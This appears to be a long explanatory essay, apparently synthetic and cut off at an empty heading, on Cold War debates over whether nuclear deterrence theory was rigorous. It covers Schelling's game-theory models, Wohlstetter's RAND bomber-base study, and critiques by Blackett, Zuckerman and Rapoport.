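# Cold War critics of nuclear deterrence theory's claim to rigor, and what their objections say about AI strategy

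## What deterrence theory claimed and the tools it used

Nuclear deterrence theory is the body of argument about how a threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attack and which forces and policies make that threat work. Civilian economists, mathematicians, physicists and political scientists wrote much of it in the twenty years after 1945. Many had ties to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that began in 1946 as a US Army Air Forces project. From the late 1950s these strategists presented deterrence as a subject that mathematics and systematic calculation could make scientific. Other scholars replied that the rigor was only apparent. The dispute mattered a good deal because the strategists' ideas influenced policy. An essay in the American quarterly VQR, written after the defence debate of 1969, described postwar strategic policy as largely their theories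 in institutional form. A similar dispute now appears in writing about how states should handle the arrival of very capable AI.

Six people are central to this history. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, led a study of where the Air Force should base its bombers and concluded that deterrence was more fragile than most people supposed. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, estimated the casualties of possible nuclear wars and asked how the country could recover from each. Thomas Schelling, an economist, analysed threats as a form of bargaining. Anatol Rapoport, a University of Michigan mathematician who worked on game theory, became one of the strategists' sharpest critics. Philip Green, a political scientist, wrote a book attacking the strategists' claim to be scientific. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist who joined RAND, called in 1949 for a science of strategy and later turned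 against much of what followed.

### Why a force that survives attack deters

Even when two countries can destroy each other's cities, it matters who strikes first, as Schelling (1960) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A first strike, meaning an attack that opens a nuclear war, can target the airfields and missile sites from which the victim would retaliate. An attacker who expects to destroy enough of them to prevent a serious reply has little to fear. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. Schelling's comparison is the revolver in the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, and so gave each a reason to draw first. On this account, a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back.

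That definition changes how one counts weapons and what is worth defending. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. An air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago is a poor prospect, but one that reliably saved a large part of the bomber force might prevent the attack altogether.

Under deterrence theory, more missiles can even be safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles for its threat of retaliation to be frightening, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to reduce it to 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker must send two at each, or 800. If it starts with 800, the attacker must send three at each, or 2,400. An arms treaty with a high ceiling might therefore leave both sides more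 secure than one with a low ceiling. Schelling chose these numbers to illustrate the logic, and he warned that the example was much too specialised to support an argument for arms races. But he thought Americans should perhaps welcome Soviet missile submarines that they could not find, since an enemy sure of its own second strike has less reason to rush into an attack.

Another worry was that fear alone could start a war. A householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, or that the other expects him to, and so have a motive to shoot in self-defence. Schelling used game theory to find out whether the same fear could drive two rational governments to war.

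### Games and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern first set it out in full in 1944. Its basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table with one player's options down the side and the other's across the top. Each cell lists both players' payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values that outcome.

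In a zero-sum game one side gains exactly what the other loses, so a single number per cell is enough. Let an attacker choose between a city worth 3 and an airfield worth 1, let the defender guard only one of them, and let a guarded target suffer nothing. The attacker's gains are:

| | Defender guards city | Defender guards airfield |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker bombs city** | 0 | 3 |
| **Attacker bombs airfield** | 1 | 0 |

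A defender who always guards the city loses the airfield every time. He does better to choose at random, guarding the city three times in four. The attacker can then expect 3 × ¼ = ¾ from bombing the city and 1 × ¾ = ¾ from bombing the airfield, so he cannot expect more than ¾. The attacker can also guarantee himself an expected ¾ by choosing at random and bombing the city one time in four. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a solution of this kind.

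The result had military uses. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955) recalled a problem about air defences from his work as an economist at RAND. According to game theory, extra defences should, in a wide range of cases, go to targets that already have some, whereas his intuition, like most people's, was to put them on undefended targets. Adding defences is equivalent to weakening the attacker, and a weaker attacker has to concentrate on the most valuable targets.

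Nuclear rivals, however, are not in a zero-sum game, because both lose heavily if war comes. Hitch thought military analysts never really faced a zero-sum game, except perhaps at the lowest operational level. Schelling built his whole book on the mixture of conflict and common interest. In a 1980 preface, he recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had admitted he didn't understand that a conflict could contain common interests until he read the book. Ideas like this may be the soundest ones the strategists took from game theory, and they need very little mathematics.

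Two non-zero-sum games come up constantly in the later disputes. In the cells below, the first payoff belongs to the player on the left. The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two prisoners under separate questioning, each of whom can go free by accusing the other. As an arms race it looks like this:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

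If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better to arm whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both arm and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
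| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the game of chicken, each driver wants to drive on if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other will not, so neither choice is always better. A driver gains the advantage by convincing the other that he cannot stop. Schelling, writing about motorists who dispute a right of way, observed that one can make such a threat by losing the power to do otherwise. Nuclear strategists also had to explain why anyone would believe a threat to retaliate, since a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, and the enemy knows this beforehand.

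### Expected utility, and a war by arithmetic

Players seldom know for certain which cell will come up, so they need a way to value gambles. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, a critical history of these ideas, illustrates the kind of choice involved with a traveller who can have Singapore for sure, or a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo. Give London a value of 10, Cairo 2 and Singapore 5. The lottery is worth

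0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

and she should take Singapore. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed how to run the reasoning backwards: if a person's choices among such lotteries are consistent, an observer can work out the values from the choices.

Schelling used both tools on the burglar problem. He gave each side a payoff of 1 for no war, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best outcome for both here, so two rational governments that can read the table will hold back. He then added a chance that a government attacks although it should not, because it is irrational, or makes a mistake, or has aims that the table gets wrong. Recomputing each cell as an expected utility gives these payoffs for one side:

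| One side's payoff | No such chance | Chance of 0.2 on each side | Chance of 0.8 on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose to hold back | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| It attacks, the other chooses to hold back | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| It chooses to hold back, the other attacks | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a chance of 0.2, a government that expects the other to hold back gets 0.64 by doing the same and 0.4 by attacking, so the peace survives. At 0.8, it gets 0.04 by holding back and 0.1 by attacking. Attacking is also better if it expects an attack, since it then gets 0 instead of −0.1. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and both governments attack. With these payoffs, war becomes certain once the chance rises above 0.5, while below that level mutual suspicion adds nothing to the existing danger.

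So this model does not produce the spiral that intuition suggests, in which each side's fear gradually increases the other's. Schelling recovered the spiral by giving both sides imperfect warning systems. A government that grows more afraid accepts weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it likelier to launch on a false alarm, which gives the other government more to fear. He concluded that each side may gain by improving the other's warning system, even at its own expense. The deduction is clean, and its result was not obvious in advance. But it assumes, as Schelling openly stated, that both governments know both probabilities exactly, a condition that probably no two governments have met.

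### From operational research to systems analysis

The larger studies at RAND were called systems analysis, which grew out of the operational research of the Second World War. Operational research used scientific method and measured data to improve existing military operations. Hitch's example is choosing the formation in which bombers should fly to attack targets deep inside Germany. The aircraft, bombs, targets and German defences were all given, and the aim was obviously to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. Analysts had at most sixteen cases to compare, and they could check their answer against the raids that were constantly under way.

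Systems analysis compares whole future weapon systems and policies by cost and effect, under large uncertainty. When the question concerns bombers ten years ahead, everything that was given becomes unknown. Ten variables with two possible values each produce over 1,000 cases, and with four values each they produce over a million. Analysts therefore have to leave things out, and Hitch admitted that they choose what to omit mostly by sheer judgment. If an analyst makes ten best guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.006. The aim is also open to dispute, because the best air force for a thermonuclear war is not the best one for small wars, and nobody can say which to expect.

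Analysts had several practical ways to deal with uncertainty. They looked for an option that came out ahead, or close to it, under every assumption. They used the a fortiori argument, granting the rejected option every favourable assumption and showing that it still lost. They also varied the doubtful figures to see whether the ranking changed. Analysing the whole system could also catch errors that specialists had missed. The Air Force had armed certain interceptors so that each had an estimated 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber it met, a high figure by the standards of the last war. RAND's analysts noticed that getting an interceptor into firing position cost far more than arming it. More armament would raise the killing power of the whole defence by nearly half and slow the aircraft only slightly. By Hitch's account, the Air Force changed its doctrine only after seeing the study.

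In 1961 Hitch left RAND to become comptroller of the Defense Department and brought a budgeting system that relied on such analyses. Quade and Boucher (1968) report in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, a RAND guide for officials who use these studies, that President Johnson later ordered every federal department to adopt the system. By then the quality of the method affected how the government spent its money.

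### Five things "rigor" could mean

The strategists' critics attacked different things, and an argument can be rigorous in one respect and loose in another. Schelling's surprise-attack model is rigorous in the most basic sense, that its conclusions follow from its premises. He claimed little more for the method. He recommended the rationality assumption, that decision-makers know their aims and options and choose the best means, because it helped produce theory, and he left it for later to judge whether the theory resembled actual behaviour or caricatured it. He wrote that the promise of game theory in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled", and in 1980 he called his old hope of steering game theorists towards such applications mistaken. Kahn seems to have been bolder. Amadae, who is hostile to the whole tradition, quotes a claim from a recent history that Kahn believed the principles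 of rational choice could explain everything about nuclear war. But Amadae also writes in the same chapter that RAND's own staff were losing faith in game theory as a science of warfare by the 1960s. Objections to the grander claims for game theory therefore apply much more to some strategists than to others.

Operational researchers had counts of sorties and losses, but deterrence theorists lacked comparable measurements. Schelling invented the 0.5 and the 0.2 in his table, and he presented them as invented. Hitch conceded that analysts can rarely assign objective utilities to the outcomes of a war, even if they can get the probabilities. Utilities can be worked out from choices among lotteries, but nobody has a record of a government choosing among lotteries over nuclear wars. Physical quantities are easier to estimate, though not as easy as one might expect. Quade and Boucher's volume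 cites an analyst's judgment that a first-rate expert working before the Second World War, with full knowledge of how its weapons killed, would have underestimated the Soviet dead by a factor of three to four. Kahn estimated casualties for a kind of war that had never happened.

The strategists also could not test their predictions in the ordinary way. As Quade and Boucher's volume points out, the only way to learn what Soviet leaders would do if an armed missile hit Moscow would be to fire one. The volume grants that analysts can verify their models only in rare circumstances and that military systems analysis cannot become an exact science. The absence of nuclear war is some evidence for deterrence theory, but it is equally what we would expect if neither government had ever wanted to attack, and the record alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

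A method is repeatable if a second team working on the same question would reach the same answer. In their preface, Quade and Boucher promise "more fruitful results, of far greater consequence and reliability, than any of its alternatives", but according to a later chapter of the same book, the client cannot repeat the study and must take much of it on trust. Hitch called the method "an advisory art with many limitations". He defended it by arguing that uncertainty, conflicting aims and an unpredictable enemy hamper a general's intuition just as badly, and that the analyst at least has to write the steps down. This is a good argument against going back to intuition, but it does not show that analysis gets large questions right more often, and Hitch allowed that the case for analysis was comparatively unproved on the broadest problems.

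The remaining sense of rigor is freedom from the analyst's politics. Alain Enthoven, who ran systems analysis at the Pentagon and whom Quade and Boucher's volume quotes at length, held that analysis must be honest, with no slanted figures or suppressed alternatives, but denied that it could be independent of values. The analyst's task was to show the policy-maker where value judgments came in, so that the policy-maker could substitute his own. Hitch divided the work the same way, saying that someone who wants an air force that will do A should choose system X, and someone who wants B should choose Y. This works as long as values enter only through the choice of A or B, which may not be the case. Quade and Boucher's volume concedes that human judgment also settles which alternatives to consider, which factors are relevant and what numbers to put in. A client who disagrees about what the Soviet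 Union wants may have no way to find where in the calculation that disagreement belongs.

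## Wohlstetter's bomber-base study and the operational researchers who doubted such work

The strongest evidence that calculation could settle a question of nuclear strategy comes from a RAND study of bomber bases. In the spring of 1951, the Air Force's Assistant for Bases asked RAND how to base the country's bombers for the rest of the decade. Wohlstetter led the study, and the top-secret report *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) presented the team's full answer. By then, Air Force officers had heard the main results in a long series of briefings and had begun to act on them.

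### Four ways to base a bomber

About 1,600 B-47 jets would make up most of the force. A B-47 could fly some 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. Along the routes the bombers would probably take, even the nearest bases in the United States were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force had therefore planned to keep most of the B-47s in the United States in peacetime and to move nearly all of them to about 70 overseas bases once war began. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the nuclear bombers, would fight from those bases.

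Wohlstetter's team considered together the distances from a base to its targets, to the best places for entering Soviet airspace, to its supplies in America, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base near the Soviet border is close to its targets but also to the enemy's bombers. The team compared four arrangements that used the same aircraft and the same home bases in the United States. The costs below, from Wohlstetter's later summary in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), are for doing the same job under a moderate Soviet attack, with the cheapest arrangement set at 1.

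| Arrangement | Main weakness | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fly from the US, landing overseas only to refuel | Needs many refuelling bases | 1 |
| Fly from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Soviet bombers catch the aircraft on the ground | about 1.5 |
| Fly from the US, refuelling from tanker aircraft | Tankers absorb most of the money | about 2 |
| Fly from overseas bases farther back | Needs tankers and is still vulnerable | nearly 3 |

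Refuelling in the air was expensive because the tankers had to fly too, and each extra tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 force that used tankers to reach 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one that operated at 1,750, and one that reached 5,200 cost ten times as much. A refuelling base overseas added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. In a RAND lecture on method, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), Wohlstetter explained the difference by pointing out that fuel is the cheapest and bulkiest part of a bombing system. Slow freighters can carry it to overseas bases in peacetime, whereas air refuelling requires aircraft to carry it in the middle of a war.

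Surprisingly, the bases farther back came out worst. Moving back reduces the number of missions that Soviet bombers can fly against a base, which would help a great deal against ordinary explosives but hardly matters against atomic weapons, because destroying bombers parked in the open does not take repeated atomic raids. The team expected one 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on a typical base.

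Bases in the United States were not safe either. With the radar network planned for 1956, a surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium-bomber force. With adequate warning the loss would fall below 20 per cent, because crews could fly the aircraft away before the bombs arrived. So the team recommended more radar and faster evacuation. They suggested evacuating automatically whenever radar showed an unusual number of unidentified aircraft, with a threshold low enough that false alarms would send the bombers up perhaps two or three times a year. They also wanted to separate the evacuation plan from the attack plan, which would presumably make a false alarm less dangerous as well as less disruptive.

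The aircraft would stop at the overseas bases nearest the enemy for only two or three hours to refuel. The plan included more refuelling bases than the traffic required, so that a Soviet planner could not know which ones to hit. Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred moving bombers out before an attack to protecting them where they stood, because an enemy could counter more bases with more bombs and blast shelters with bigger ones.

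### What the Air Force did with it

Wohlstetter described the study's reception in a November 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books. An Air Staff committee reviewed the draft report for months. SAC adopted the main recommendation in its Emergency War Plan in October 1953, and the Air Force Council endorsed it the next month. By his figures, the new arrangement saved about $9 billion at 1953 prices because fewer bombers could do the same job. That saving counts against the suspicion, common among critics of RAND, that the strategists existed to justify more weapons.

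This is a participant's account, written in anger thirty years afterwards. Other documents support parts of it. RAND's background note to the follow-up study confirms that the work answered questions from the Air Staff, and adds that General Vandenberg, the Air Force's Chief of Staff, had it speeded up in 1952. It is harder to judge how much of the change to credit to the team. In their 1954 report they pointed out that the Air Force already planned to operate its heavy bombers much as they recommended, and that recent programmes had adopted refuelling bases for some of the medium bombers. Their own briefings may have prompted some of these changes.

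The team did not claim to have solved the problem permanently. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the measures recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with essentially no warning. For the next decade they proposed methods including hardened shelters, which Wohlstetter expected to fail in turn once missiles became accurate enough.

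### Choosing without knowing the number

Nobody in 1953 knew how well a Soviet bomb would perform against an American airfield. A hypothetical example shows how much that uncertainty matters and how the a fortiori method deals with it. Suppose that 100 bombers stand on exposed bases and the enemy aims three weapons at each base. Each weapon has an independent probability *p* of destroying all the bombers there. A bomber survives only if all three weapons fail, so the expected number of survivors is 100 × (1 − *p*)³.

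| Chance that one weapon destroys the bombers on its base | Bombers expected to survive |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 3 |

With 34 bombers a country could still retaliate on a large scale, and with three it might not retaliate at all. If an analyst took 0.5 as the best guess and announced that 12 bombers would survive, he would be implying that he knew far more than he did.

But the analyst may only need to choose between exposed bases and an alternative. Suppose the alternative is shelters that cut each weapon's chance to 0.1. Then 100 × 0.9³, or about 73 bombers, survive. Using the a fortiori method, the analyst assumes the figure in the range most favourable to the exposed bases, 0.3, and even then only 34 bombers survive there. If the true figure is 0.5 or 0.7, the shelters' advantage is larger, so the analyst can recommend them without knowing which figure is right.

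A fair comparison has to include the cost of the shelters. If sheltering the force costs as much as 40 bombers, the same budget buys 60 sheltered bombers, of which about 44 survive. That is still more than would survive without shelters, and sheltering keeps this advantage until it costs as much as about 53 of the original 100 bombers.

The weak point is the assumed 0.1 chance that a weapon destroys a sheltered bomber, because the method requires pessimistic assumptions about the favoured option and generous ones about the alternative. If heavier bombs raise that chance to 0.3, the advantage of shelters disappears. If the enemy sends ten weapons at each sheltered base instead of three, only 35 bombers survive. The real team rejected aircraft shelters for the 1950s for roughly this reason. They judged that shelters would help against medium-sized bombs but not against large ones delivered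 with normal accuracy.

Wohlstetter's team made assumptions that favoured the overseas bases. Because bombers based near their targets fly shorter missions, the team assumed they could fly twice as often as bombers based in the United States, although Soviet attacks on the bases might well have made them fly less. For the same budget, the American-based force with ground refuelling still destroyed its targets faster, because an overseas force had to spend so much on supplies, defences and bombers that never got off the ground. The team also assumed that the Air Force would know its losses in advance and could stock exactly the right reserves, which helped the rival systems more than their own. For the air-refuelled force, they left out the cost of bombers lost while trying to meet several tankers in succession.

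Wohlstetter explained in 1968 why arguments like this succeed more often than one might expect. Large organisations change slowly while technology changes fast, so an existing plan is often bad enough to lose the comparison even when every doubt is resolved in its favour. He thought systems analysis was useful more because routine decisions were so bad than because the method was so good. It is therefore much less help when two options are close, and no further help once the analyst has to ask whether the exposed bases deserve 0.3 or 0.2.

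The method also guards only against uncertainties that the analyst has thought of and quantified. Wohlstetter and his colleagues acknowledged that their comparison held several things fixed. They had studied only the bombers that the Air Force already planned to buy, and most of their campaigns used one set of targets, Soviet industry. They conceded that overseas bases had an advantage for attacks on an advancing army's supply lines, where targets change quickly, and would look better if the Soviet atomic force turned out to be much smaller than expected.

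### Blackett and Zuckerman

Two of the best-known sceptics were British scientists who had done operational research during the Second World War. P. M. S. Blackett, a physicist and Nobel laureate who had served as a naval officer in the First World War, helped organise Britain's anti-aircraft defences and then the convoys that protected shipping from U-boats. Solly Zuckerman, who had trained in medicine and studied the behaviour of apes, advised Allied commanders on bombing. He later became chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence.

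Blackett published his attack in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961 and reprinted it as "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking" in *Studies of War* (1962). Zuckerman, who quoted him at length in 1985, took from him the warning that the assumptions in an abstract model of war determine its answers. Blackett also charged the strategists with a double standard. They held that the West must plan for what the Soviet Union could do, while the Soviet Union should plan for what the West intended to do. He found it absurd to expect Soviet planners to trust the West's own opinion of its morals.

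*Judgment and control in modern warfare* (Zuckerman, 1962), published in *Foreign Affairs*, brought a similar scepticism to American readers. Zuckerman returned to the subject in July 1985 in a review of Gregg Herken's *Counsels of War*, a history of the civilians who advised Washington on nuclear weapons. According to Wohlstetter's letter of reply, Zuckerman described the RAND strategists as "instant experts" who worked in isolation, knew nothing of logistics or the limits of weapons, and applied "game theory and probability calculations". He also said they had influenced public opinion but had no effect at all on policy, and that SAC had learned nothing new from the base study.

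These charges rested on the idea that scientists earn the right to advise on war by studying real warfare. Zuckerman praised Blackett as the father of operational research as applied "to real, not imagined, events". He recalled that the commanders he had worked for did not ask his opinion until he had learned what happened in actual operations. He could not see how years in industrial quality control had prepared Wohlstetter to plan strategic operations.

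### Did the analysts know enough about operations?

Wohlstetter had the stronger argument on this charge. His team included an aeronautical engineer, a civil engineer who had built bases overseas, two specialists in military logistics and costs, and four military veterans, including a combat bombardier. They had access to the Air Force's plans and exercise results. They briefed officers in each main branch of the Air Staff and at the major commands, who would have to fly under the new plan and had good reason to look for mistakes in it.

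Zuckerman admitted in his reply that he had never heard of the base study before he read Herken's book. He fell back on the point that everyone knew airfields were vulnerable, though Wohlstetter had already agreed that almost everyone did. The Air Force needed to know whether its planned force, with its particular bases, radar cover and operating habits, could do its job under attack, and whether a quite different arrangement could do it for less. Knowing that airfields were vulnerable would not have told anyone that bases halfway back were the worst choice.

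Zuckerman was more convincing about influence outside the United States. He wrote that in many years of work on British and NATO nuclear policy, he had never heard anyone responsible for decisions mention Wohlstetter's name, or game theory in connection with a practical problem. That is compatible with Wohlstetter's account, because the Air Force had not allowed foreigners to see the report. Another contributor to the exchange, the writer Thomas Powers, thought that the military had always kept real war planning to themselves, and that the strategists mainly influenced defence secretaries who needed something to say in public. If Wohlstetter's dates are right, the base study is an exception.

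Secrecy also kept Blackett from reading the study. He wrote in 1961, and the Air Force did not declassify it until 1962. He could read "The Delicate Balance of Terror", Wohlstetter's public essay of 1959, which set out the theory of second-strike forces. But by Wohlstetter's own description, that essay contained nothing of what his team had discovered about the vulnerability of the actual bombers. Blackett and others outside the government could therefore read the theory but not inspect the best work behind it. This made it harder for them to be fair to the study and gave them a reasonable ground for distrust.

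### Numbers without a war to check them

The complaint that such studies lacked data is partly right. Blackett could test a change in convoy tactics against the next month's sinkings, but Wohlstetter's team had no atomic attack on an airfield to observe. They wrote in 1954 that they had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union would be capable of in 1956. But they could measure much of their material, including how far a loaded B-47 could fly, what a runway cost, how much warning a radar gave, and how hard a bomb shook a building. Wohlstetter insisted that general models were of little use without such details, and complained that academics who wrote confidently on deterrence did not know whether a force used 28 bases or 400.

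The team tried a range of values for the quantities that nobody could measure. When they raised the assumed Soviet attack on the overseas bases from 30 bombs to 120, the cost of fighting from bases near the Soviet Union rose until it matched the cost of relying on tankers. The cost of the American-based force with ground refuelling barely changed.

Some of the figures look more exact than they were. In one of the 1954 comparisons, a campaign with air refuelling cost 320 per cent of one with ground refuelling, but in the comparison Wohlstetter quoted in 1968 it cost roughly double. Different assumptions about routes and Soviet defences probably account for most of the difference. The 320 per cent figure was misleading if taken as a measurement, but ground refuelling was cheaper in both comparisons, and the Air Force only had to decide which arrangement to use. Blackett's warning that assumptions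 determine answers therefore applies much more to the size of the advantage than to the ranking.

In 1968 Wohlstetter defended such analyses more generally, arguing that they had worked best where technology dominated the result. His example was the French nuclear bombers, which operated from about ten bases. If 50 or 100 missiles of known accuracy and explosive power struck without warning, an analyst could say with some confidence that the bombers would not survive, because the outcome depended on a few measurable quantities. He noted the paradox that analysts could predict some features of a kind of war that had never happened better than those of the kind that had gone on for centuries.

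Ground war was where they did worst, because terrain, training and morale affect everything and vary from one place to the next. The usual tool was a pair of equations that the British engineer F. W. Lanchester published in 1916. If X and Y are the sizes of two opposing forces, each shrinks at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

dX/dt = −*k*ᵧY and dY/dt = −*k*ₓX

where *k*ᵧ and *k*ₓ measure how fast one unit of Y or X destroys the enemy. It follows that *k*ₓX² − *k*ᵧY² stays constant throughout the battle. A side outnumbered four to one can therefore break even only if each of its units is sixteen times as effective as each of the enemy's. Wohlstetter pointed out that in 1967 the published counts of aircraft put Israel at close to that disadvantage against its neighbours. The equations could not have told either side how the war would go.

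The 1967 war also bears on the base study, though Wohlstetter did not use it this way. Israel opened the war with a surprise attack that destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. The attack used conventional explosives against a much smaller force, but it is about as close as history comes to a combat test of what his team had feared for SAC.

Wohlstetter's paper contains a warning against calculating only the parts of a war that are easy to calculate, although he may not have meant it as one. He showed that the United States, from 8,500 miles away, could deliver four times as much to the border of Thailand and Laos as China could from 450 miles. The result contradicts the natural assumption that a country's strength falls steadily with distance from home. But it measures only the ability to supply a war there, and the United States did not win in Vietnam even though it had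 no trouble supplying its army in 1968.

### Game theory and the choice of ends

Blackett and Zuckerman both blamed game theory, but they were mostly wrong to do so. In 1968 Wohlstetter wrote that such analyses had made "little or no use of game theory", and in 1985 that it had played no role at all in the base study. He had already made much the same defence against Blackett in 1964, in "Sin and Games in America", an essay also aimed at Rapoport. In his 1958 lecture, however, he described how the team worked out the enemy's best reply to each choice of bases and then compared the choices assuming that reply. He called this "one kind of minimax analysis". To minimax is to pick the option whose worst result is least bad, the same reasoning that solves the zero-sum game between an attacker and the defender of a city and an airfield. The team therefore used an idea from game theory without its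 mathematics. They had no payoff matrix, and they never asked what a Soviet leader would give up to avoid a war.

Wohlstetter had a better answer to the charge that analysts merely calculate what follows from their assumptions. He argued that in a study of whole future forces, the analyst must also question the client's aim. If the aim is to have as many bombers as possible survive a Soviet attack, the best plan might be to take them apart and bury them under concrete in the Antarctic, where they would be safe but useless. The team used survival as an intermediate test and then moved to a broader one, the cost of destroying given targets despite Soviet defences and Soviet attacks on the bases.

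Another case shows two reasonable aims in conflict. Somebody had proposed spending over a billion dollars to make the enemy believe that SAC was vulnerable at a place where it was not, so that he would waste his bombs there. Wohlstetter objected that this might help the United States in a war but could also start one. An enemy who thought he could destroy SAC might attack it together with the cities, miss SAC and hit New York. Judged only by the number of surviving bombers, the plan would have looked good.

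The same concern gives him a partial answer to Blackett's charge of a double standard. In the lecture he described a hypothetical force at overseas bases that could destroy three-quarters of the Soviet bombers if it struck first but could barely retaliate if it did not. He called such a force a provocation rather than a deterrent. He was judging American weapons as a Soviet planner would, without giving the United States credit for good intentions.

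Blackett's objection still has force against the larger conclusion Wohlstetter drew in public, that the nuclear balance was fragile and depended on hard work over bases, warning and control. "The Delicate Balance of Terror" presented this conclusion as a reply to the many eminent people, Blackett among them, who thought that deterrence followed once both sides could deliver nuclear weapons. The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) expressed the same belief, welcoming Blackett's essay and holding that the deterrents on both sides "really deter".

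The base study supports Wohlstetter on the physical facts, but it does not show how tempted a Soviet government would have been to attack. Even if 120 bombs had destroyed 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers, some 240 to 400 would have been left. Wohlstetter could answer that these survivors would then have had to move to overseas bases, where a few more bombs would destroy most of them, and Blackett could reply that no sane government would stake its cities on everything going so well. The calculations do not settle this disagreement. Wohlstetter told his audience in 1958 that deterrence "in general does not enter directly in our models", and that analysts tended to mention it in the preface and then measure what the bombers could do in a war. Deciding how many surviving bombers were enough to frighten Moscow required a judgment about Soviet leaders, and this was one of the points on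 which Brodie later broke with Wohlstetter's school.

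## Anatol Rapoport on game theory, numbers and conscience

Wohlstetter's team could estimate how many bombers would survive an attack, but not how much a Soviet government might want to attack. Game theory's payoff matrix has a place for what each side wants, but Anatol Rapoport denied that anyone could fill it in for a nuclear war or ought to act on the result. Rapoport worked on the mathematics of game theory himself, which made him harder to dismiss than Blackett, who called the theory's influence "almost wholly detrimental" and reasoned that investors and card players would have taken it up if it worked.

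### A mathematician among the peace researchers

Rapoport's family were Jewish socialists who left the Soviet Union for the United States when he was a boy. He was a concert pianist until 1937 and then took up mathematics at the University of Chicago, as Simpson (2018) relates in *Game Theory and Peace Research*. He defended his dissertation two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor and joined the Air Force. In *Three Modes of Conflict* (1978), a lecture he gave in Hiroshima, he recalled that when he returned to Chicago on leave, in a captain's uniform, armed guards would not let him into the mathematics building. After the war he learned that mathematicians like himself had been working there on Enrico Fermi's atomic reactor.

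In 1954 he went to a new research centre for the behavioural sciences in California. There he met the son of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who had treated arms races rather like weather. In Richardson's model, a country's arms spending rises faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has itself. If two countries respond equally strongly, their combined spending *z* changes at the rate

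d*z*/d*t* = (*k* − *a*)*z* + *g*

where *k* measures how strongly each reacts to the other's arms, *a* measures how much the burden of its own arms restrains it, and *g* stands for grievances (or, if negative, goodwill). If *a* is larger than *k*, spending settles down. If *k* is larger, the result depends on the starting point. With *k* − *a* = 0.5 and *g* = −100, for example, spending of 205 keeps growing and spending of 195 shrinks away.

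Richardson applied his equations to the budgets of the main European rivals from 1908 to 1914 and concluded that they were in this unstable condition. By his figures, combined budgets only £5 million smaller would have led towards disarmament. Rapoport warned against taking that conclusion entirely seriously, but he thought the mechanism of mutual fear was real. He liked to quote Richardson's remark that the equations show "only what can happen if people do not think". Duncan Luce, a young mathematician at the same centre, was studying game theory, which deals with what happens when people do think.

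Rapoport moved to the University of Michigan in 1955 and helped found the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which first appeared in 1957. He and Schelling were not yet opponents. Schelling wrote for the first issue, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* he praised Rapoport's "magnificent essay" on Richardson. Tomas Rangil's *The Making of a "Science of War and Peace"* (2006) traces their differences to a conference at Michigan in October 1959. Schelling came away doubting that he shared the group's outlook, since he thought military policy, used intelligently, could itself serve peace.

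Rapoport saw some value in game theory. According to the summary of his *Scientific American* article, *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory* (December 1962), the technique cannot solve human conflicts but can teach people what solving them rationally would require. In another book he compared it to psychology, which gives people insight into themselves without telling them how to manage others. One result he did report with approval was a modest one about a system whose rules everyone knows. A study of coalitions in Congress found that an American president has most power over legislation when his own party holds about 55 per cent of the seats.

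### Filling in the matrix

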